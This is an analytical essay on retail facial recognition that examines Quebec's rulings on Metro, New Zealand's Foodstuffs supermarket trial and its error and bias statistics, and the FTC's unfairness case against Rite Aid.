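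CAN-TECH Law's *Facial recognition technology is not “appropriate” in the retail context* says the report "essentially shuts down" the use of watchlists in shops. That is a fair prediction for ordinary retailers, but McEvoy left a small opening by writing that companies would need "a highly compelling case" for using the technology at scale in places open to the public.

### Quebec: one system, two tests

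Quebec already requires the kind of notice McEvoy wanted. Companies must tell the province's privacy regulator, the CAI, at least 60 days before they start using a biometric database. So the CAI knew in September 2024 that the grocery and pharmacy group Metro planned a trial of facial recognition against shoplifting and fraud, before the company had scanned anyone. In October, Metro agreed to the regulator's request to hold off while the CAI investigated.

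Metro intended to list adults recorded by its cameras during thefts or frauds in which the police had intervened. It wanted to test two systems, one that would measure 56 points on the face, such as the distance between the eyes, and one that would use AI to generate a mathematical signature. Either system would compare everyone entering or leaving the chosen stores with the list.

The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025) began with section 44 of a provincial technology statute, which prohibits anyone from requiring people to have their identity verified or confirmed biometrically without their express consent. Metro did not plan to seek consent and gave several reasons why it didn't have to.

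Metro's best argument was that its software would identify people, which it said is different from verifying or confirming an identity. Engineers would largely agree, since they use "verification" for the one-to-one check on a phone. The CAI read the statute more broadly, taking "confirmation" to mean the one-to-one check and "verification" to include a search against a list. It noted that the section appears under a heading about methods of identification, and that Canadian courts read privacy statutes generously. The broad reading also makes better sense of the law, because on Metro's reading a person who unlocks a door with her own fingerprint would have a right to consent, while a stranger scanned without knowing it would have none.

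Metro also argued that the software captures a face at one stage and compares it at another, so the comparison captures nothing. The CAI replied that fingerprint locks and biometric time clocks also work in stages, and that the section would apply to almost nothing if the stages counted separately. Finally, Metro argued that its security cameras had already collected the pictures lawfully, and that Quebec law allows further use of existing information to prevent fraud. The CAI held that taking a picture of a face and extracting measurements from it are two separate collections.

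Metro wrote on the CAI's form that people who objected could stay out of the stores in the trial. The regulator decided that scanning everyone automatically at the door, with no other way in, still amounted to requiring the scan.

Metro asked the CAI to weigh privacy against the company's duty to protect its employees. The CAI refused to do so at that stage because the only test under the statute was whether the database infringed people's privacy, and collecting face data without the required consent plainly did. On 18 February 2025, the CAI prohibited Metro from putting the database into service.

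The CAI had postponed the question of necessity under Quebec's general privacy law. On 1 April 2026 it decided that Metro's collection was necessary, according to National Law Review's *The CAI’s Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026). The regulator first asked whether the company's aims were important, legitimate and real, then whether the scanning was connected to them, kept to a minimum, and more beneficial than harmful. Metro reported about C$30 million in losses from external theft in 2024. That averages about C$18,000 per location if it covers all 1,638 of Metro's food stores and pharmacies, but the company also gave the CAI incident records and reported rising security costs for the stores it had chosen.

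Metro's arrangement had features that Kmart's lacked. Metro limited the trial to ten named stores, promised not to keep templates of people who didn't match, and would hold listed people's data for no more than 18 months. It could document that the milder measures it had already tried fell short. It also cited safety, as well as theft and fraud, as a reason for the trial. The case shows that a retailer concerned mainly with financial losses can sometimes pass a balancing test.

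The CAI gave little weight to deterrence, and worried that listing people on the strength of a police report, without a conviction, creates a "presumption of guilt". It recommended against pooling data from stores with no regional connection, which is close to the opposite of Facewatch's business. It also found the evidence of accuracy weak. One of Metro's suppliers admitted that he "had no idea" how the software made its face signatures, because he only resold it. Gowling WLG's *CAI strengthens its oversight of biometrics and SINs* lists the system's unproven effectiveness among the disadvantages the regulator weighed.

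It is odd to call a system necessary before anyone has shown that it works. The CAI dealt with this by keeping control of the trial. Metro must report every six months for two years, particularly on false matches and bias, and the CAI can revise its decision if the results are poor. That is a sensible way to learn from ten stores, although the shoppers there bear the risk in the meantime.

Quebec enforces its necessity test. In September 2024, the CAI ordered a printing company to stop using facial recognition to let employees into its premises (Joli-Coeur, Fine and colleagues, 2025, *Québec privacy commissioner continues to set high bar for biometric data processing*). That system involved far fewer people than Metro's. But key cards can control entry nearly as well as facial recognition, while a shop can't use cards to identify returning thieves.

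The CAI approved Metro's system when weighing its benefits, but prohibited it because the law required consent. The approval does not cancel the prohibition, which Metro has challenged in the Court of Québec. The appeal was still pending in July 2026. If the court upholds the ban, Metro will need express consent to run the trial, and its representative has told the CAI's investigator that getting it from suspected thieves is impossible.

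## Foodstuffs North Island: measuring whether the system works

When Quebec's regulator approved Metro's ten-store trial, nobody knew how well the software would work in those shops. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative with more than 300 stores, had already run a larger trial to find out how well facial recognition worked in its own. It used the technology in 25 New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. An outside firm evaluated the results, and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, held a parallel inquiry. In June 2025 he found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The trial also produced public figures for how much harm the system prevented and how often it was wrong, which the published rulings on Bunnings and Kmart did not provide.

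### Why Foodstuffs ran a trial

Foodstuffs had used facial recognition since at least 2018, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*. Consumer NZ found the technology in 29 stores in November 2022. Liz MacPherson, the deputy privacy commissioner, said afterwards that the company did not seem to have recorded whether the system kept people safe, and that her office would not want to see it in every store without a trial. Foodstuffs ran a trial after the Commissioner asked it for evidence, according to Wright's *Fighting violence with facial recognition* (2024).

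Webster's office commented on the company's privacy impact assessment and recommended that it delete unmatched faces immediately. In April 2024, two months into the trial, Webster opened a formal inquiry, and his staff visited ten of the stores.

Some critics thought the regulator was too close to the project. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen points out that the regulator had proposed the trial, and that Foodstuffs supervised the interviews with store staff and paid the evaluator. The payment proves little, because companies normally pay for their own evaluations. The regulator's role is more awkward, because it helped to shape the safeguards and then judged whether they were good enough. But its early involvement also meant that Foodstuffs had to collect data from the start.

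### Who went on the watchlist, and what staff did with an alert

Each supermarket kept its own watchlist and did not share it with other stores. The list was for people who had recently done something seriously harmful in that store, such as violence, threats or high-value theft. According to Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, including elderly people and people with known mental health conditions. Entries lasted up to two years.

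Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current rules, which are more detailed. Two authorised employees must check that a person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough. Stores can also list accomplices, such as getaway drivers, for three months.

Two trained employees had to verify each match the software found before anyone acted. The system deleted unmatched faces within a minute and matched ones by midnight if staff took no action. According to early figures in the NZ Herald, staff asked the person to leave in just under half of cases, only watched them in about a quarter, and did nothing in another quarter.

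### What a 16% fall means

The analytics firm Scarlatti designed and evaluated the trial, setting out to compare the 25 stores with a similar number that did not use facial recognition. According to Foodstuffs' announcement on Scoop, *Foodstuffs North Island's Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success*, staff logged incidents in Auror, a crime-reporting platform. The main outcome was serious harmful behaviour, meaning assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct.

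Comparison stores are useful because crime rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cameras. Suppose serious incidents rose from 100 to 105 in the trial stores and from 100 to 125 in the comparison stores. Without the software, the trial stores would probably have reached 125 too, and 105 is 16% below that. Evaluators call this method difference in differences, and a "reduction" measured this way can occur even while crime is rising. Total recorded incidents across all Foodstuffs' North Island stores were 41% higher in July to September 2024 than a year earlier.

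Scarlatti's best estimate was a 16% reduction in harm, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, said this was equivalent to around 100 serious incidents, and Foodstuffs later gave the figure as 115. That averages four or five incidents avoided per store during the trial, or about one every seven weeks. Barker attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders before they did more harm, and the rest to offenders staying away.

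Foodstuffs announced the 16% reduction without a margin of error, which a rough calculation suggests could be wide. If the software prevented 115 incidents, and that was 16% of the total expected, the stores had about 600 incidents instead of about 720. If the evaluators compared four counts of about 600 incidents each, for trial and comparison stores before and during the trial, chance variation would give the ratio between them a standard error of about √(4/600), or 8%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would then run from about 1% to 28%. This is an illustration, not Scarlatti's own calculation. A longer record of past incidents would narrow the range, and clusters of incidents caused by the same person would widen it. The system probably did reduce harm, but the 16% estimate is imprecise.

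### Weaknesses in the estimate

The comparison stores lost interest and, according to Sagen, who cites the inquiry report, stopped reporting regularly. Sagen says the evaluators came to rely on how outcomes changed over time. They had good reason to, because when comparison stores log only some of their incidents, crime there looks lower than it is and the software looks less effective than it is. But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of facial recognition from the effects of anything else that changed during the same months.

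The stores were not assigned to the two groups at random, either. Stores with unusually bad crime tend to improve somewhat anyway, as with Bunnings' high-risk stores. Repeat offenders also seem to have been a bigger problem in the trial stores. Foodstuffs North Island says they committed 58% of recorded incidents in stores with facial recognition between 2023 and 2025, against 47% across all its stores. Some of that gap may be because the software makes repeat offenders easier to recognise. If the rest reflects a real difference between stores, those with fewer repeat offenders should expect a smaller benefit.

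Foodstuffs' stores had also tried other measures, including more security, better training, changes to store layout and, in smaller stores, fog cannons. If trial stores added guards in the same months, a comparison over time would count the guards' effect as the software's. Even without new guards, the 16% is the combined effect of the software, new signs, newly trained staff and managers who knew that the regulator was watching.

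Changes in reporting probably pushed the estimate the other way. Staff in the trial had more reason to log incidents, and trial stores became about 40% better than comparison stores at recognising people banned under trespass notices, according to the NZ Herald. Both changes would tend to raise recorded incidents, so the true fall may have been larger than measured. For the same reason, the company's later estimate that breaches of trespass notices fell by 31% is fairly good evidence of deterrence.

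Displacement is harder to rule out. Someone who avoids one supermarket because of its cameras may go to another, which would not recognise him because stores didn't share their lists. If the second supermarket was in the comparison group, his offences there would make the trial store's results look even better.

Webster wanted to know whether facial recognition made a significant difference compared with less intrusive options. The trial's biggest gap is that it compared facial recognition only with whatever ordinary stores were already doing. No group of stores got extra guards instead, so the trial can't show whether spending the same money on guards would have prevented more or fewer than 115 incidents. This matters because, as Sagen notes from the inquiry report, most people in the company's own survey preferred more security staff to facial recognition in principle.

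Consumer NZ raised a different objection in October 2024, when the preliminary estimate was 130 incidents avoided in 25 stores. Foodstuffs had reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores over an earlier six-month period, so the trial stores seemed to have prevented as many incidents as the whole company normally had. Foodstuffs refused to release the data that would have settled the question. The two figures probably counted different things. Under a broader definition that includes threats, burglary, robbery and breaches of trespass notices, the company recorded 7,257 harmful events in 2025, or about 3,600 per six months, which makes 100 or so avoided incidents plausible. Foodstuffs could have avoided the confusion by publishing the number of incidents it expected in each group of stores.

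The company has kept measuring since the trial. By July 2026 the evaluator estimated that facial recognition had prevented 369 serious incidents since February 2024, a reduction of 13%. It also estimated a 23% fall in shoplifting. If 115 of the prevented incidents fell within the trial, the system prevented about 16 a month during the trial and about 12 a month afterwards. The effect seems to have weakened somewhat, which fits Sagen's warning that deterrence from cameras fades. Foodstuffs does not explain what the evaluator compared the stores with after the trial ended, so the later figures are harder to assess than the trial result.

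### How the same errors can look tiny or large

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports that the facial recognition technology (FRT) scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same person. The software sent 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, leaving 534 unconfirmed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
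| Alerts per scan | 1,742 ÷ 225,972,004 | About 1 in 130,000 |
| Unconfirmed alerts per scan | 534 ÷ 225,972,004 | About 1 in 423,000, or 0.0002% |
| Share of alerts unconfirmed | 534 ÷ 1,742 | 31% |
| Unconfirmed alerts per store | 534 ÷ 25 | 21, or one every ten days |

The best public estimate is that 31% of alerts identified the wrong person, though the true share could be higher or lower. Some unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, because someone on the watchlist could have left before anyone checked the footage. Staff may also have confirmed some matches wrongly.

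The rate per scan and the share of alerts describe the same 534 alerts. The rate is tiny because almost all of the 226 million scans were of people on no watchlist, and the software correctly ignored nearly all of them. The share is large because correct alerts were rare too. The software produced a correct alert about once in 187,000 scans and a wrong one about once in 423,000, so there were roughly three wrong alerts for every seven correct ones:

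share of alerts that are wrong = (1/423,000) ÷ (1/423,000 + 1/187,000) ≈ 31%

The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how often listed people come in. If they had come in ten times as often, there would have been about 12,080 correct alerts and still 534 wrong ones, so only 4% would have been wrong. If they had come in a tenth as often, 82% would have been wrong. The system works partly by deterrence, and as listed people learn to stay away, correct alerts become rarer while strangers who resemble them keep triggering false ones. Staff in a store where the system works well could end up seeing mostly false alerts, and might then check them less carefully.

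The error rate per scan also understates a customer's risk of being wrongly flagged. The total works out at about 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than a supermarket's daily customers, so the cameras must have scanned most customers several times. If they scanned each customer ten times per visit, the software would have wrongly flagged about one visit in 42,000. The system deleted 99.999% of faces within a minute, which shows that alerts were rare but not that they were correct.

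The totals also show that a match threshold isn't the percentage of alerts that are correct, although the Commissioner's office described it as the "likelihood of the images matching". Foodstuffs set the threshold at 90% or higher throughout the trial, but staff could not confirm almost a third of the alerts.

The published figures don't show how many people on the watchlist entered a store without triggering an alert. That number would help explain the estimated benefit, because staff can't approach an offender whom the software misses.

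### The people whom staff wrongly approached

Most false alerts did no harm because employees checked them first, but the published number of wrong approaches grew with each new examination. In September 2024 Foodstuffs announced one misidentification and four cases in which staff had established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out that those four were also mistakes, which made five. Scarlatti's final report noted nine, including two people whom staff had asked to leave. The inquiry estimated up to 13 cases in which staff had approached someone without the required two-person check or had later discovered that they had the wrong person.

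The error rate again depends on the denominator. Staff approached someone after about half of the alerts, or roughly 870 times. Nine mistakes are 0.5% of all alerts but about 1% of approaches, and the second figure matters more to someone staff have stopped. Foodstuffs North Island said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". Staff confirmed only 69% of alerts, so that claim makes sense only if the company counts as successes the false alerts that staff rejected.

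Poor records make the true number of wrong approaches uncertain. Sagen quotes the inquiry report as listing another 104 alerts with incomplete notes. In 70 of them, the notes were unclear about both the match and whether staff had approached the person. In 31, staff had approached the person but had not recorded whether the match was right, and three more were unclear in other ways. She adds these to the 13 and calls all 117 potential failures of the checking process, though a missing note doesn't show that staff approached the wrong person. If all 117 were wrong approaches, the error rate among approaches would be about 13%, not 1%. The true figure is probably much closer to 1%, but stores can't demonstrate that because their notes are incomplete.

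In the best-known case, staff at New World Westend in Rotorua formally barred a Māori woman from the store even though she had shown them identification. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to Wright. The two-person check is supposed to prevent this. Webster's office had warned of a "computer says yes" risk, meaning that people trust an alert because a machine produced it, and the Rotorua staff seem to have trusted the alert over her identification.

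After two misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%, according to *Facing the future*, law firm Simpson Grierson's summary of the inquiry. It has since risen to 93%. The published totals combine the months before and after the change, so they don't show how many false alerts the higher setting prevented or how many listed people it missed.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrong approaches to a failure in the human process, and somebody should have stopped each one. But Sagen reports that the inquiry counted poor watchlist images among four causes of one serious misidentification, and found that Foodstuffs should have checked for them before the trial began. The software and the employee both compare the customer with the watchlist image, so a blurry one hampers both. Raising the threshold would also be an odd remedy if only the staff were at fault.

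The evaluators thought facial recognition had probably made staff more likely overall to approach someone wrongly, because staff approached more people. Guards working from memory also sometimes stop the wrong person, but nobody had counted how often.

### Māori and Pacific shoppers

When the trial began, Webster said he was particularly worried about Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers because the software had not been trained on New Zealand's population. Foodstuffs replied that the developers had used several datasets, including one with Polynesian faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's Foodstuff defends its use of facial recognition*. The inquiry accepted that training on similar groups in Australia reduced the risk, but Webster concluded that "we can't be completely confident" that the technology had dealt with bias.

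The trial could have tested this, but Foodstuffs, citing privacy, collected no ethnicity data about the people it misidentified. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data and AI ethics, told Consumer NZ that he understood the difficulty, since asking customers whether they are Māori could offend them. He thought staff could have noted their own impression of the customer's ethnicity instead.

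Nine wrong approaches would be too few to reveal a pattern, but 534 unconfirmed alerts might be enough. If a group made up 20% of shoppers, it should account for about 107 of those alerts, give or take about 20. A count of 150 would be a strong sign that false matches fell unevenly. The system deletes the pictures by midnight, which protects shoppers from misuse of their data but also destroys the evidence an auditor would need. An employee would therefore have to record the shopper's group during the check.

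Even software that is equally accurate for every group can wrongly flag some groups more often than others, because a false match usually involves someone who looks like a person on the watchlist. If a store's watchlist is mostly Māori, most of the customers it wrongly flags will probably be Māori too. A store that counts errors by ethnicity would therefore also need to record the ethnic make-up of its watchlist, so it could tell whether a disparity came from the software or from whom it had put on the list.

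To address the remaining doubt, the Commissioner insisted on human checks. These are necessary, but the same kind of check failed in Rotorua, and Foodstuffs itself trains staff about unconscious bias. Webster also expected the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and stores' responses. In its 2026 assessment, Foodstuffs promises to review the system for bias, check watchlist entries every quarter and delete any that show bias. It also offers misidentified people a resolution based on tikanga, or Māori customary practice. But the assessment contains no error figures by skin tone or ethnicity.

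### The Commissioner's conclusion, and the new Code

Webster found that the intrusion was high because the system scanned every visitor, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He gave particular weight to deletion, which he thought made the privacy impact on most visitors very small. Australia's Tribunal later reasoned similarly about Bunnings, whereas Kind had treated the scanning of everyone as the main harm.

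The system made about two million scans for each serious incident it prevented. Many people would accept that much scanning to spare a checkout worker an assault, though some of the 115 incidents were verbal abuse or disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs cites a survey of over 1,000 adults in which 79% accepted the technology in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. It also reports no detectable change in sales at the trial stores compared with other stores. The sales figures are weak evidence of consent, because 95% of New Zealanders use one of the two big supermarket groups in any given week and many have nowhere else to go. Only 67% of surveyed customers knew that their store was using facial recognition, despite the signs.

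In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the findings, the regulator called the trial effective but said the results needed "a degree of caution". Webster's finding covered only the trial as Foodstuffs had run it. Before making the system permanent or adding stores, the company had to:

- bring its written rules and system settings into line with what stores actually did
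- consider whether 92.5% was a high enough threshold
- keep the watchlist to genuinely harmful behaviour and not extend it to ordinary shoplifting
- check that stores had issued trespass notices for the offences that put people on the list
- go on reviewing whether the system was still effective enough to justify its use

Foodstuffs has acted on some of this, although its current criteria could still allow the watchlist to grow. A person can be listed for theft only if it involves high-value items, but there is no minimum value for damage to a store's products or property. Webster told other retailers that his finding was not a general approval, and B2B News (2026) reported that Bunnings had reviewed the finding before designing its own New Zealand rollout.

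The inquiry applied the ordinary privacy principles, which the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 has since made stricter for face scanning. The Code became law under the Privacy Act, the public broadcaster RNZ reported in *Stricter rules introduced for using facial recognition tech* (2025). It took effect in November 2025 and gave organisations that already used biometrics until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must now show that the processing is effective for a lawful purpose and that no reasonable alternative with less privacy risk would work. It must also put suitable safeguards in place and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate, given the privacy risk, the benefits and the cultural effects on Māori. A benefit that goes only to the company has to outweigh the risk substantially, so a shop that wants only to save money faces a harder test than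 one that protects its staff.

In its new assessment, published in the month of the deadline, Foodstuffs argues that the system protects staff and customers, that the trial showed it works, and that other methods are less effective. It rejects weapon detectors and cameras that track suspicious behaviour because they do not identify repeat offenders before they act. Guards can, but Foodstuffs says their memories are unreliable and they change shifts. As in the Bunnings case, if a company defines its aim as recognising known people, few other tools can achieve it. The Code's question about alternatives would be a harder test if the company had to compare how many assaults each method prevents. Foodstuffs already has an estimate for facial recognition, and it could get one for guards by adding them to some stores and measuring the results in the same way.

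## Rite Aid: false matches treated as consumer harm

Foodstuffs could work out that its staff did not confirm 31% of alerts, because they had to check each one and usually recorded the result. Rite Aid, which ran facial recognition in hundreds of American pharmacies from 2012 to 2020, recorded no outcome for most of its alerts. When the FTC took the company to court in December 2023, it argued that Rite Aid had run an unreliable system carelessly, and that staff had followed, searched, accused and ejected innocent customers as a result. The FTC did not argue that scanning shoppers' faces was wrong in itself.

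Most of the public detail comes from the FTC (2023) complaint. Rite Aid settled the allegations without a trial, but many of them draw on the company's own records.

### From a blurry photo to an instruction

Rite Aid switched its facial recognition supplier from FaceFirst to DeepCam in 2018, according to Bitzionis (2020), who summarised a Reuters investigation. Most of the stores with the software were in or near big cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the scanning, and it instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to journalists.

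The watchlist covered people Rite Aid believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores, and some people the police were looking for. Each entry had a picture and, if known, the person's name, year of birth and alleged behaviour. Employees enrolled screenshots, phone photos, and pictures of driving licences and of faces on video monitors. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely, whereas Foodstuffs removes people after two years at most.

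Match alerts went to employees' work phones. Each alert showed the stored picture, the new one and an instruction that depended on why the person was on the list. The usual instruction was to approach the person and ask them to leave, but staff had to call the police at once if Rite Aid considered the person potentially violent. A milder instruction was "Observe and Provide Customer Service". Another told staff to escort a pharmacy patient to the pharmacy, so Rite Aid knew that some people on its list would come in for medicine.

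The software gave every match a similarity score, called a "confidence score", and Rite Aid and its suppliers chose the threshold for an alert. But the alerts generally didn't include the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

### Alerts for people on the other side of the country

In one five-day period, a single watchlist entry produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles and others in cities from Seattle to Norfolk, Virginia. No one person could have made all those visits, but employees asked several customers to leave because the system had matched them to the entry.

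The FTC used distance to identify likely false matches across the system. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software sent over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 alerts followed a faraway alert for the same database entry too quickly for one person to have plausibly caused both. This method probably misses most errors. If the software confused a Brooklyn shopper with a thief enrolled at another Brooklyn store, the distance between the stores would not reveal the mistake.

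Rite Aid made such errors more likely by comparing customers with people enrolled far away. A shoplifter from the Bronx is very unlikely to visit a store in Los Angeles, so using his picture there adds almost no chance of a correct alert but gives the software one more face to confuse with every customer's. Foodstuffs avoided this by keeping a separate list for each store.

Employees in the Bronx uploaded one picture on 16 May 2020 that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. That picture accounted for about a fifth of the 5,000 long-distance alerts and nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in the period, which implies a total of more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks. If about 200 stores were using the system, the figure Reuters reported, they averaged at least nine alerts each per week, compared with just over two for the supermarkets in the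 Foodstuffs trial.

### What Rite Aid allegedly failed to do

After a pilot, an internal presentation recommended expanding the system and listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance", which is a risk to the company. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had never assessed how a false match could harm a customer, such as by stopping them from buying medicine or getting them arrested. Both harms were easy to foresee, because Rite Aid had told employees to remove people and call the police. The FTC also alleged that the company hadn't considered whether women or some racial groups would be harmed more.

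Rite Aid didn't find out how accurate the software was before using it. It didn't ask its first supplier for test results, and it signed a contract in which the supplier disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid should have realized from the disclaimer that nobody else was going to check the software, even though a disclaimer doesn't prove that software is bad and may only be meant to limit the supplier's liability. Rite Aid then ran the pilot without measuring how often the software made false matches. By the time it changed suppliers, it knew or should have known that the first system made many mistakes, but again it obtained no test results. The second supplier's alerts warned only of a "PROBABLE match".

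Rite Aid had rules for watchlist pictures. The lighting had to be even, both ears had to be equally visible, and the person had to have a neutral expression and no glasses. These are roughly the standards for a passport photo, and few pictures of shoplifters would meet them. One employee told the supplier that most of the enrolled camera images were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. Rite Aid could have left people off the list when it had no usable picture, but it was training security staff to enrol as many people as possible. One entry carried an instruction to contact the police, and an executive complained to the supplier that it had already caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded.

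Company policy called for authorised employees to receive one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that they had. The training mostly covered how to use the website and app and how to add people to the list. It mentioned false matches briefly or not at all, and did not teach staff how to compare two faces. Some employees used the system without authorisation, and so without training.

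The FTC's last allegation was that Rite Aid did not track mistakes. Its first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they did so for only about a third. For the Bronx entry, they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of alerts. All of the recorded outcomes were bad matches, but Rite Aid left the entry active.

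This last failure looks like the most serious, because good records would have exposed the others. A weekly list of the entries with the most bad matches would have shown Rite Aid which pictures to delete, even if the company had never tested the software or read a study about bias. The list would also have taken little extra work, because the second system already had the button.

### What staff did with a wrong alert

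A false match does little harm until somebody acts on it. Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was right, and to call out the person's name before asking them to leave. But by July 2020 most database entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of an entry without a name. The company did not require them to check identification first.

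Staff also often went further than instructed. When the instruction was only to observe the customer or provide customer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. Some of these customers may have been on the list, but staff were still only supposed to observe or serve them.

The complaint describes how false matches affected a few people. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after one, and her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset. In another store, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. One customer wrote to the company that "every black man is not [a] thief" and that walking into a store now felt different.

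The case of the blonde woman suggests that a human check does not make false matches harmless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that a person reviewing matches may be unable to correct the software, because it often compares faces better than people do and makes its mistakes on difficult pairs. That explains errors between lookalikes, but the Rite Aid employees missed an obvious difference, which suggests that they responded to the alert before comparing the pictures. Bunnings and Foodstuffs had more people check each alert, but the Rotorua case shows that even then staff can trust an alert over a customer's identification.

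### How the FTC showed an uneven effect

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group. Yet about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. A store in one of those areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere, since (60 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 6. Rite Aid had prioritized stores in what it called "urban" areas and along public transport routes. The FTC accused it of never considering whom this choice would affect, not of choosing stores by race.

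The difference between cities and suburbs is less convincing as the only explanation for this because Reuters (2020) found a gap within two cities. Its journalists visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020, looked for the equipment and interviewed employees. They used census data to describe the people living within a quarter of a mile of each Manhattan store and three-quarters of a mile of each Los Angeles store. According to Gizmodo Australia, they found the system in 33 stores, including 17 of the 25 in poorer areas. Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have it as those in richer areas. Differences in theft might explain some of this gap, but Reuters' figures don't show how much.

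The FTC alleged that the software was less accurate for some groups than others, though even with equal accuracy, unequal exposure would have led to unequal harm. Rite Aid had never measured errors by race or sex, so the agency used confidence scores instead. Alerts in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mainly White areas, and alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. Alerts for entries with typically feminine names also tended to have lower scores than those for entries with masculine names.

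This evidence is reasonable but indirect. The complaint doesn't give the size of the differences. A flagged shopper may not belong to the neighbourhood's largest group. Poor cameras in those stores could also have lowered the scores, as could a shortage of genuine offenders, which raises the share of alerts that are wrong. The comparison by name could include only entries with names, which were a minority by July 2020. The FTC also named Latino customers among those especially likely to suffer harm, but it didn't report a difference in scores for mainly Latino areas. Its evidence for them was that they were more likely to live near a store with the system.

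The FTC's press release stated as fact that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities, but the complaint supports this only as a likely inference. However, the FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to check for such differences, so the agency did not need to know exactly how large they were.

### Why the FTC called it unfair

The unfairness test also limits the FTC. According to an FTC speech on the test's history, the agency alarmed Congress in the 1970s by using its power over unfair practices against what it saw as violations of public policy. The agency responded in 1980 with a policy statement that made consumer injury the main criterion, and Congress put the principles into law in 1994. Under section 45(n) of the US Code, *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* (2019), the agency may treat public policy as evidence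 but not as the primary basis for calling a practice unfair. The FTC therefore had to show that Rite Aid's practice injured customers, or was likely to, and that the injury met three conditions. Arguing that secret scanning or unequal treatment was wrong would not have been enough.

#### The injury must be substantial

The FTC (1980) explained in its policy statement that a substantial injury usually involves money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. Embarrassment alone might have been a weak basis for the case, but the FTC also alleged that employees had kept people from buying prescription medicines, searched them and called the police. Under the same statement, a significant risk of concrete harm also counts as substantial, so the agency did not have to find a customer whom the police had wrongly arrested. The Federation of American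 Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to facial recognition errors by March 2026, though the cases it describes involve police searches rather than alerts in shops.

The FTC tied the injury to false matches, so its case did not rely on any harm to customers whom the cameras scanned and correctly ignored. An injury can also be substantial if it does a small harm to many people, and the FTC might have used this to argue that scanning every customer was an injury. That would have brought its case closer to Kind's objection to Bunnings.

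A practice can harm consumers even if the harm falls mainly on one group. In May 2023 the FTC issued a policy statement on biometric information, and WilmerHale's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Biometric Technologies* (2023) notes that the agency said it would consider a practice from the viewpoint of any group at particular risk. Under that approach, a low average rate of false matches would be little defence if most of them fell on Black customers. Rite Aid had switched its system off almost three years earlier, so the statement explains the FTC's thinking but was not a rule the company had ignored.

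#### Consumers must not be able to avoid it

Rite Aid's customers did not know about the system, so they had no reason to shop elsewhere. Mondaq's *As Biometrics Technologies Evolve, Consumer Risks Follow, Warns FTC*, which summarizes the FTC's 2023 statement, explains that failing to disclose biometric collection can itself deprive people of the chance to avoid harm.

A clear sign probably would not have defeated the FTC's case entirely. A customer can't tell whether her face resembles a stranger's on the watchlist, so a sign would not tell her she was at risk. She could avoid the store, but that may be hard if it has her prescription or is the only pharmacy nearby. The FTC recognised in its 1980 statement that people can avoid almost any injury in some sense, but that the steps needed may be too expensive to be practical.

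#### The benefits must not outweigh it

The FTC devoted one sentence to the system's benefits, asserting that they did not outweigh the harm. It did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. Rite Aid could have argued that less theft benefits consumers through lower prices and safer stores. The company's own savings would count only if they helped consumers or competition.

The FTC made this part easier by defining the unfair practice as using facial recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk of false matches. So the benefits to weigh are those of skipping the precautions, such as the money saved by not testing the software or training staff properly, and these are small. If the agency had challenged all use of facial recognition, it would have had to weigh the harm against all the theft and violence the system prevented. Bunnings gained a similar advantage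 by defining its problem as repeat offending.

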